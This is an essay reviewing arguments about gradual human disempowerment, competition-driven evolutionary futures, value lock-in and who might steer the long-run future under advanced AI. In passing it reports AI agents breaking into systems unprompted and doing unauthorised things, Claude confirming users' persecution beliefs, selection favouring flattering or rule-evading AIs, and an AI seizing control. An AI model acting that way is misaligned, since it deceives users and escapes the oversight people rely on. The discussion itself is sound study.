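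He is right that *Gradual Disempowerment* treats people as rather passive. But it does name competition as a mechanism, and it answers the point about different institutions: if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens, the most powerful economies may be the ones whose citizens have the least influence. How much this matters depends on how severely countries punish one another for falling behind. Conquest has been rare since 1945, so a country that adopted AI slowly might stay poorer for a long time without being taken over by a rival.

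Workers who resisted machines in the past had mixed results. The Luddites began breaking textile machines in England in 1811, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Farm workers who smashed threshing machines in 1830 had more success. The courts transported hundreds of them to Australia, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé found that the machines did not return on the old scale for years.

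Jedlička also mentions the Hollywood writers who struck in 2023. After 148 days they won a contract that bars studios from making them use AI. They won because the studios still needed scripts. A strike by writers whom AI could fully replace would have cost the studios nothing, so this kind of resistance works best before the technology is good enough to make it urgent. The AI companies' pauses in the summer of 2026 also suggest that feedback can slow AI down, but the companies were reacting to break-ins by their own systems rather than to a loss of human influence.

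Jedlička doesn't say when resistance would succeed, and he acknowledges that his mechanisms aren't a predictive model. He also allows that events could follow the gradual scenario for years before a sudden revolt interrupted them. His critique therefore gives good reason to doubt that the future will be smooth, but less reason to expect it to be good.

### What 1.5 million conversations showed

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs that individuals were already losing influence over their own lives. They examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two, Douglas and Duvenaud, helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

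The study defines a conversation as disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, leads them to value judgments that aren't really their own, or leads them to act against their values. One AI model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model then rated the rest on a four-point scale from none to severe. Its ratings were within one point of human ratings more than 95% of the time, though that is a fairly generous standard with only four points.

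| What the model looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| User in a severely vulnerable state | about 0.3% |
| Severe risk of distorted beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs that the user had adopted value judgments not their own | None found |

In the worst cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that governments or relatives were secretly persecuting them. Other users sent partners or family members messages that Claude had written, and later came back to say they regretted it. Moderate or severe risk of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of the total.

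The true rates of harm could be higher, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never tell Claude. But Sharma and colleagues had no comparison group. Friends also encourage people to send angry messages, and nobody knows how often that would happen in 1.5 million conversations between friends. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe risk became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase could have several causes, including a change in the kinds of people who left ratings.

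The study shows very little about whole societies. It doesn't measure who owns the machines, who pays taxes or whether votes count. Someone who correctly understood that AI had taken his job and made his vote worthless, and who acted on his values as well as he could, would not count as disempowered by its definition. A country could also contain many people with distorted beliefs and still depend on all of them for its income. Sharma and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that individual disempowerment could become connected to the disempowerment of whole societies if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone and produce work that reflects the people's values less well.

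### Another bureaucracy, or a new kind of competitor?

Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowering them. This is consistent with AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's 2023 argument that natural selection will act on AI systems. Selection requires only that systems differ, that new ones resemble old ones, and that some spread more than others. If people keep the systems they like, systems that flatter them will spread, whether or not anyone intended to build them that way.

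Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfish systems, meaning ones that spread in ways that harm other people, with or without selfish intent. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second company has more ways to make money, and if it does better, others will copy it. AI generations can also be very short. By the earlier formula, a variant with an advantage of 1% per generation needs about 920 generations to spread from 1% to 99% of the population, which would take about two and a half years at one generation a day.

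Selection can also favour traits that serve people. Farmers have bred sheep for wool for thousands of years without making them better at escaping. If buyers, courts and inspectors can tell which AI systems serve them well, they can make honesty an advantage. Hendrycks's argument is strongest when people can't tell, as with the users who approved of conversations that may have misled them.

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare these models to writing, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. They think it is a mistake to treat the models as agents at all. A market price summarises what millions of people know and want, though none of them knows it all. A language model also summarises an enormous amount of human writing, so someone who asks it for a job application letter is drawing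 on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

Farrell and colleagues claimed in March 2025 that large models are fundamentally different from agents. That claim has held up poorly, since by July 2026 OpenAI's agents were breaking into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. The researchers did allow that future systems might be more like agents. Their comparison with bureaucracies doesn't depend on this claim, because a bureaucracy can do great harm without being an intelligent agent.

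The comparison between AI and markets or bureaucracies is less reassuring if *Gradual Disempowerment* is right about why bureaucracies serve people. Clerks, traders and voters make up these older systems, and some of them can refuse, strike or leak a document. Farrell and colleagues point out that markets and bureaucracies would have no effect without people's ability to learn and form new goals. An AI system that supplied those abilities itself would differ in kind from a market, even if it had grown out of one.

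Farrell and colleagues also observe that societies controlled earlier technologies by adding other institutions, such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks. Creating these took sustained effort by people inside and outside the industries concerned. They also tended to come late. By the time the US Congress created federal deposit insurance in 1933, about 9,000 banks had failed in four years and millions of depositors had lost savings, though they could still vote.

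## Could advanced AI let people choose the long-run future?

American voters could still demand deposit insurance after thousands of banks had failed. By contrast, *The Future of Human Evolution*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), describes futures in which nobody could repair the damage, because competition would already have eliminated everyone who might want to.

Bostrom imagines that people learn to copy their minds into computers. A copied mind, or upload, can hire specialised software to do its arithmetic, then its writing, and eventually its decision-making. Uploads that keep some of their thinking for pleasure gradually lose out to those that hand over more of it, which can do more work for less money. The result may be an enormously rich and complicated economy with nobody conscious in it. In his other scenario, the workers stay conscious but do only dull work, because they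 would lose income by spending time on music or friends.

Bostrom doubts that competition among uploads would preserve joking and dancing. People do these things partly to show off their wit and health, much as a peacock does with its tail. But uploads wouldn't need to attract mates, and an inspector could examine their minds directly. Showing off can also be pure waste. Among the Kwakiutl of the American Northwest, for example, chiefs competed by destroying their own property in public.

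Bostrom wants to undermine the belief that evolution will keep improving life because it has done so up to now, but he doesn't predict either future. Suppose life died out early on 999 planets in every 1,000. Anyone able to think about the question would still live on one of the other planets, with a long record of progress behind them. They would see the same record if progress were almost certain, so they can't infer from it how likely progress was. He also accepts that the most efficient minds might be roughly human in size and abilities, in which case competition would leave room for minds like ours.

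### Why present-day freedom may not last

Assadi calls futures like these evolutionary, meaning that competition pushes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Such a future needn't be bad. Not every kind of competition leads to one, since people set up elections and many markets on purpose. Assadi still counts a future as chosen if the main powers reach it through a compromise that fully satisfies none of them.

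Rich countries can now keep up many practices that put them at a disadvantage. Assadi expects this freedom to shrink if incomes stop growing, for a reason he takes from the economist Robin Hanson's *This is the Dream Time*. Wealth per person has been rising only because income has grown faster than population, and income can't keep growing forever. If world output grew by 2% a year, it would be 10⁸⁰ times as large as today's after about 9,300 years. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to yield as much as the whole world economy does now.

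Once economic growth stops, a growing population would bring back a Malthusian economy. Hanson thinks most of our distant descendants will live near subsistence if they are free to have as many children as they like. He later argued in *dreamtime drift* that rich people can live long and happily while acting on false beliefs because their wealth cushions their mistakes, a protection that people near subsistence lack.

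Low birth rates in most rich countries now seem to count against Hanson, but an average can hide a small group that is growing fast. If the Amish kept growing at their rate since 1900, there would be eight billion of them in about 280 years. They almost certainly won't, because land is limited and customs change. The Hutterites, another Anabaptist group, averaged nine children per woman in a 1953 study that Bostrom cites, but their birth rate has since fallen considerably. So a return to subsistence through ordinary births could take a very long time or never happen. Minds that can copy themselves would make it much more likely. Bostrom thinks a population of uploads could double within days, and no economy could match that for long.

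Assadi's other reason is that selection works poorly while technology keeps changing what is useful. If AI helps people discover most of what there is to discover, technical change will eventually slow, and competition will have time to favour whatever works best with the final set of tools.

### Bostrom's tax

Bostrom considers banning the creation of minds that would outcompete ours. He rejects this as the main solution for two reasons. New kinds of mind could also arise through learning or from new combinations of parts, and some people alive today would gladly give up leisure to make more copies of themselves. He prefers to change what competition rewards, by taxing minds that outsource everything and subsidising those whose lives we think are worth living.

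Suppose outsourcers' wealth grows by 5% a year and everyone else's by 4%. If the two groups start out equal, the outsourcers will be about 120 times as rich after 500 years. A government could stop this selection within its own country by taxing away 0.5% of the outsourcers' wealth every year from the start and paying it to the others, since both groups would then grow at 4.5% and stay equal. But selection between countries would continue. A neighbouring country that started out equally rich, contained only outsourcers and had no such tax would be about eleven times as rich as the first after 500 years.

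Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. It could be a world government, a stable alliance, a very powerful AI system, or even a moral code so widely shared that people reliably enforce it. Because it would have no outside rivals, it could tax its most productive members without being outcompeted.

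He also asks why people who value art and friendship couldn't pay for them with their own money. He answers that richer minds might rob them, their descendants might come to want other things, and each might leave others to fund the survival of their kind. The last is the same collective action problem the fish farmers face, but over millions of years.

### Three ways out

Assadi thinks any of three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many independent powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. Bostrom's argument leaves out the third. A country that nobody can conquer may keep its tax even if its neighbour becomes eleven times as rich.

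A world government could form by agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency already helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it suspects of trying to build weapons. If such agencies could use force against states that defied them, they would together amount to a government. A new ideology could also unite much of the world. Assadi notes that in the year 600, someone guessing who might later rule the Middle East and North Africa would have considered the Persian and Byzantine empires but not Islam, which didn't exist yet.

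AI might instead make conquest possible by speeding up one country's growth. If a country with 15% of world output grew by 30% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, it would produce 95% of world output after about 20 years. Assadi compares this to the Industrial Revolution, which he says took Britain from about 1% of world output to 15%, but Maddison estimates that Britain's share peaked at about 9%, and Britain never came close to conquering the other great powers. Nuclear weapons also let poor countries deter rich ones, so a large economic lead might not be enough for conquest unless it brought a way to stop missiles.

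Independent powers can sometimes manage without a government over them. In the 1970s, fishers at Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered places and assigned the places by lot. Each boat then moved along one place a day, so everyone got a turn at the best spots. The fishers themselves caught anyone who cheated.

States find this harder, partly because they can't see each other's strength. Suppose two countries dispute land worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If both think the first has a 60% chance of winning, war is worth 50 to the first and 30 to the second, so any division that gives the first between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting. But if the first puts its chance of winning at 80% and the second puts its own at 60%, they expect 70 and 50 from war, and no division of 100 can give them both that much.

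Even countries that agree about their chances of winning a war may not trust each other. One might use the land it gains in a deal to grow stronger and then demand more. AI could help with both problems, for example by inspecting weapons without revealing other secrets, or by running machines that two rivals built together to enforce a treaty. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to cooperate almost perfectly, because each could show the others its code.

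Assadi is less confident. In 2015 a programming contest asked for software that would seem, even to expert readers, to check nuclear warheads honestly under a disarmament treaty, but would secretly pass fakes. The winning program changed how much data it compared, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. Today's AI systems are much harder to read than a short program. Better technology might help liars more than inspectors, though nobody knows whether it will.

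The sea protected the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands for thousands of years by keeping farmers away. Distances between stars might one day protect whole civilisations in the same way, and in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will put separate groups of galaxies permanently out of each other's reach. People who value something other than growth could compete hard until they were safe and then live as they pleased. But they would have to keep their values through a very long period of competition, which tends to change values.

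### What three coin tosses imply

Assadi uses the three conditions to calculate a minimum probability of an evolutionary future. The minimum is the product of three estimates: the chance that there will be no world government, the chance that coordination fails if there is no world government, and the chance that defence isn't strong enough if there is neither a world government nor coordination.

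| Chance that each condition fails | Minimum chance of an evolutionary future |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 51.2% |

Someone who thinks each condition has a 50% chance of holding should therefore give an evolutionary future at least a 12.5% chance. These numbers are illustrations, and Assadi doesn't defend particular ones. The 12.5% is a minimum because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition, or might collapse after a million years. It also assumes that people survive and keep control of their AI systems long enough for the question to arise. If there is a 20% chance that they don't, the 12.5% becomes 10%.

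The calculation assumes that an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions fail. That could be wrong, because competition might happen to favour what people want, as it did with Alain's fishing boats, or selection might be too weak to change much. If an evolutionary future would follow only half the time, the result should be halved. It would then be the contribution of this one route, since an evolutionary future could also happen under a weak world government.

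Assadi could protect the assumption by counting coordination or defence as "strong" only when it is enough to stop unwanted competition. The assumption would then be nearly true by definition, but the three probabilities would be much harder to estimate. Still, he is right on his main point, that getting the minimum below 1% requires great confidence about the distant future, such as being more than 99% sure that one particular condition will hold, or almost 80% sure of each of the three. Little in the evidence justifies that much confidence.

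### The Choice Transition

A world government could prevent unwanted competition from its rivals and still have no idea what future it was creating. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas argue that deliberate steering would also require the people or institutions in charge to see far enough ahead to understand new social forces before these grew strong, to care about the distant future, and to be able to act together. They call the change to a world steered deliberately the Choice Transition.

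Earlier forces in history could not foresee what would replace them. Biological evolution, for instance, produced human culture, which then changed the world much faster than genes could. After a Choice Transition, whoever was steering history could notice a new force like this early and decide whether to allow it. They wouldn't need to control everything. Many people who disagreed about most things could steer together if they were good at spotting developments none of them wanted and agreeing to stop them.

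AI could supply much of what people now lack to choose the long-run future. It could help a government work out what a law might do in fifty years. It could also make bargaining easier. Two companies might each give their secrets to an AI negotiator, then delete both negotiators after they found a deal so that nothing leaked. It is less clear that AI would make anyone care more about the distant future. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas suggest that people who already care about it will put more effort than others into shaping those who come after them, so their share of influence may grow.

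AI could also make the future harder to steer. A company today can treat its staff well and still survive, because its competitors employ people with consciences and can't expand overnight. An AI-run competitor might have neither limitation. If thousands of such companies competed, their interactions could produce new forces that are as unplanned as today's markets but act much faster. Better forecasting methods would then help little, because the world would also be harder to forecast.

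Cotton-Barratt and Douglas nevertheless think a Choice Transition is very likely at some point, because the owners of those companies could see where things were heading and make a deal. This seems too confident, since the owners of Alexander's fish farms could also see where things were heading. One reader of the essay objected that steering would require controlling every kind of competition forever, including competition between ideas in the minds of the people steering, since people learn by trying ideas and keeping the ones that work.

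If AI also does most scientific research, the whole transition might take a few years. People might then have to agree on a direction before they understand what is happening.

### How AI could make institutions last

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill asks whether anything people do now could still matter in the very distant future. The effects of most choices seem to fade over time, but he thinks this could soon change, because AI might remove the main reasons past rulers couldn't make their plans last.

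In MacAskill's central example, a power that dominates the world wants to preserve a constitution. It trains an AI system to understand the constitution, with the goal of enforcing it. It builds every police and military robot to obey that system, and stores copies of the system in many places so that no accident can destroy them all. The system's goals might drift as it learns, so its builders occasionally start up the original copy and ask it whether the current one is still faithful. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

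Death has been one of the main limits on rulers. Mary I of England had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but she died in 1558, and her half-sister Elizabeth soon outlawed the Mass. A ruler who could live indefinitely, or leave an exact digital copy, would not have to worry about a successor reversing their policies. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the government and army with copies of himself.

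Rulers have also been unable to stop children from disagreeing with their parents. If most future minds are AI systems, the makers of those systems will choose their values. A dictator could then have subjects designed to approve of him sincerely, and he would not need secret police. Moral views could also become fixed in a free society if well-meaning parents and companies gave every new mind the views of the day, because no one would then discover what was wrong with those views. People might also alter their own minds. For example, a believer could make his faith immune to any evidence, perhaps because his friends expected it.

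Other changes would remove outside shocks. A civilisation that had invented nearly everything would have few new inventions left to threaten its rulers, and a world government would have no foreign enemies. Space settlement could also make early advantages permanent. MacAskill thinks people might be able to send probes to other stars soon after AI begins to speed up research, and star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack. If so, whoever claimed star systems first, or was rich enough to buy them at a government auction, might keep them indefinitely.

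These mechanisms could produce lock-in, a state of affairs that persists for a very long time and is hard to reverse. MacAskill prefers to talk about persistent path dependence, because rulers might be able to change course but never want to.

A regime wouldn't need all these tools at first. If it could secure itself for ten years, it could use that time to prepare for the next twenty, and those twenty to prepare for the next forty. MacAskill calls this lock-in escape velocity. Suppose the regime has a 10% chance of falling in each period, and each period is twice as long as the last. It would have a 35% chance of surviving the first ten periods, which add up to 10,230 years, but it would still fall eventually. If it also halved the risk each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, it would have about an 81% chance of never falling. So permanent lock-in requires rulers to keep getting better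 at holding power.

MacAskill estimates that events this century will reduce the variance in the value of the future by about a third, mostly through things other than human extinction or an AI takeover. If the future could only be wonderful or worthless, and each looked equally likely today, a reduction of a third would mean that a well-informed person in 2100 could put the chance of a wonderful future at about 79% or about 21%, depending on what had happened. He gives the estimate as his own view and doesn't derive it. The argument also relies on AI faithfully keeping the goals it is given, but the companies' pauses in 2026 followed cases in which their systems did things nobody had authorised.

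### Hanson on decay

Hanson doubts that any design could last so long. In *Will Design Escape Selection?*, he accepts that people's plans have often changed the details of history, but thinks competition and selection best explain its overall trends. People who hope for a good future usually imagine it as the result of a design, but he thinks they overlook that large, complex structures rot. Firms, legal systems and old software all tend to become harder to change and work less well, and in the past competitors eventually replaced them. A world government strong enough to control competition would have no competitor to replace it. He expects it to forbid settling other stars, because distant colonies could escape its control, and then to decay slowly, causing civilisation to decline too.

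MacAskill's stored copies address only part of Hanson's argument. They prevent copying errors, but old software usually fails without any copying error, because the machines and programs around it have changed and years of repairs have made it hard to understand. Similarly, an AI system that remembered a constitution perfectly could still apply it badly to a world its drafters never imagined. MacAskill could reply that the surroundings would stop changing once people had invented everything. But a government might have to survive a long and turbulent period before then, and Hanson's argument is strongest for that period.

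Decay wouldn't necessarily bring the government down, either. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who feared that a totalitarian world state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation might even make it more stable. The Ottoman Empire lost wars to states with better armies, but a world government would have no rivals. If Hanson and Caplan are both right, a world government could last even if it worked worse every century.

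### Lewis and the power of one generation

C. S. Lewis objected to control of the future even if it worked. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he imagined an age that could decide the values of all its descendants, so that "all men who live after it are the patients of that power". Lewis thought this would give a few hundred people, whom he called the conditioners, power over billions, although such progress is usually described as humanity's power over nature.

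Parents have always tried to shape their children. Lewis thought good parents passed on a morality that they were bound by themselves, like old birds teaching young ones to fly. The conditioners would regard morality as something they could manufacture, so they would be more like poultry-keepers, who raise birds for their own purposes. He believed that right and wrong don't depend on what anyone wants, and that without this shared standard any rule over others is tyranny.

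The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks Lewis confused several things. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who cares only about making paper clips. You push it towards another button, which instead creates Bob, who loves joy and is glad to be alive. You haven't enslaved Bob, or broken into Alice's house and rewired her brain. Bob makes his own choices for his own reasons, although you could predict them. Everybody's values come from somewhere, and Bob is as free as he would be if his had come from chance instead of your choice.

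Carlsmith recognizes that AI training is often less innocent than this, because developers usually keep adjusting the same system rather than creating a finished mind in one step. At some point the system may have values that it doesn't want them to change. If such a system can be wronged, altering it would be closer to rewiring Alice. He also thinks influence over the future can be tyrannical even when nobody is brainwashed. His example is a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself.

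The copies would be as free as Bob and would approve of everything, so the wrong must lie partly in what the dictator did to everyone else. The future belonged to them as much as to him, and they had no say in it. Carlsmith's reply to Lewis works for an individual such as Bob, but it doesn't remove the worry that a few people might choose for billions. Carlsmith partly accepts this, and notes that even if everyone alive today chose democratically, they would be very few compared with all the people affected.

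If people today refused to choose the values of future generations, those generations still wouldn't be free to choose their own, because chance, natural selection and less scrupulous people would shape their values instead. Carlsmith sees no reason in principle to prefer these influences.

### Who would do the choosing?

The fewer people who hold power, the easier it is for them to act together. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas therefore think centralised power would face fewer obstacles to a Choice Transition than a broad coalition would. This is probably the most worrying feature of their argument, because it means the easiest way to bring the future under human control would leave most people with no control over it. AI could help a small group rule without relying on deputies it can't trust, and full automation would weaken workers' bargaining power.

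MacAskill expects the kind of person who becomes a world dictator to be more sadistic and narcissistic than average. A dictator would also not need to listen to critics, so he would be less likely to find out he was wrong. Bostrom and Assadi also fear a permanent tyranny, and neither recommends a world government now. Assadi thinks improving coordination may be more promising. He adds that if competition decides history, people should doubt they can stop it by making good decisions.

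An AI system might also choose the long-run future, because someone gave it that role or because it took control itself. That would be a Choice Transition by Cotton-Barratt and Douglas's definition, which requires someone to steer but doesn't require whoever steers to be human.

### What each would accept

| | A good outcome | What would spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Conscious beings with lives worth living keep a secure place, alongside many other kinds of mind | Competition leaves no such beings, or an oppressive regime becomes permanent |
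| Assadi | Leaves open which futures are good, including whether an unchosen one could be | The future falls far short of the best that was possible |
| Cotton-Barratt and Douglas | A broad coalition gains control before any single power can, and then thinks carefully | One person or AI system seizes control |
| MacAskill, for Forethought | People with different moral views can still argue, trade and change their minds | A few people fix their own values for ever |
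| Hanson, in *Will Design Escape Selection?* | Competition continues among better kinds of organisation, and our descendants spread through space | A world government stops them and decays |
| Lewis | Each generation passes on a morality that it also obeys | One generation manufactures the values of the rest |
| Carlsmith | People become much wiser first, then decide by a fair, inclusive and legitimate process | A rushed or tyrannical choice |

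Bostrom and Hanson would probably disagree most sharply over when the first ship should leave for another star. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could postpone large-scale settlement until it was sure that the settlers, and everyone they created, would keep its basic laws. Hanson would see that delay as the start of the decline he fears. If the ship left early, its passengers could try a way of life that nobody on Earth would have allowed, and their descendants might eventually return with more ships than Earth had.
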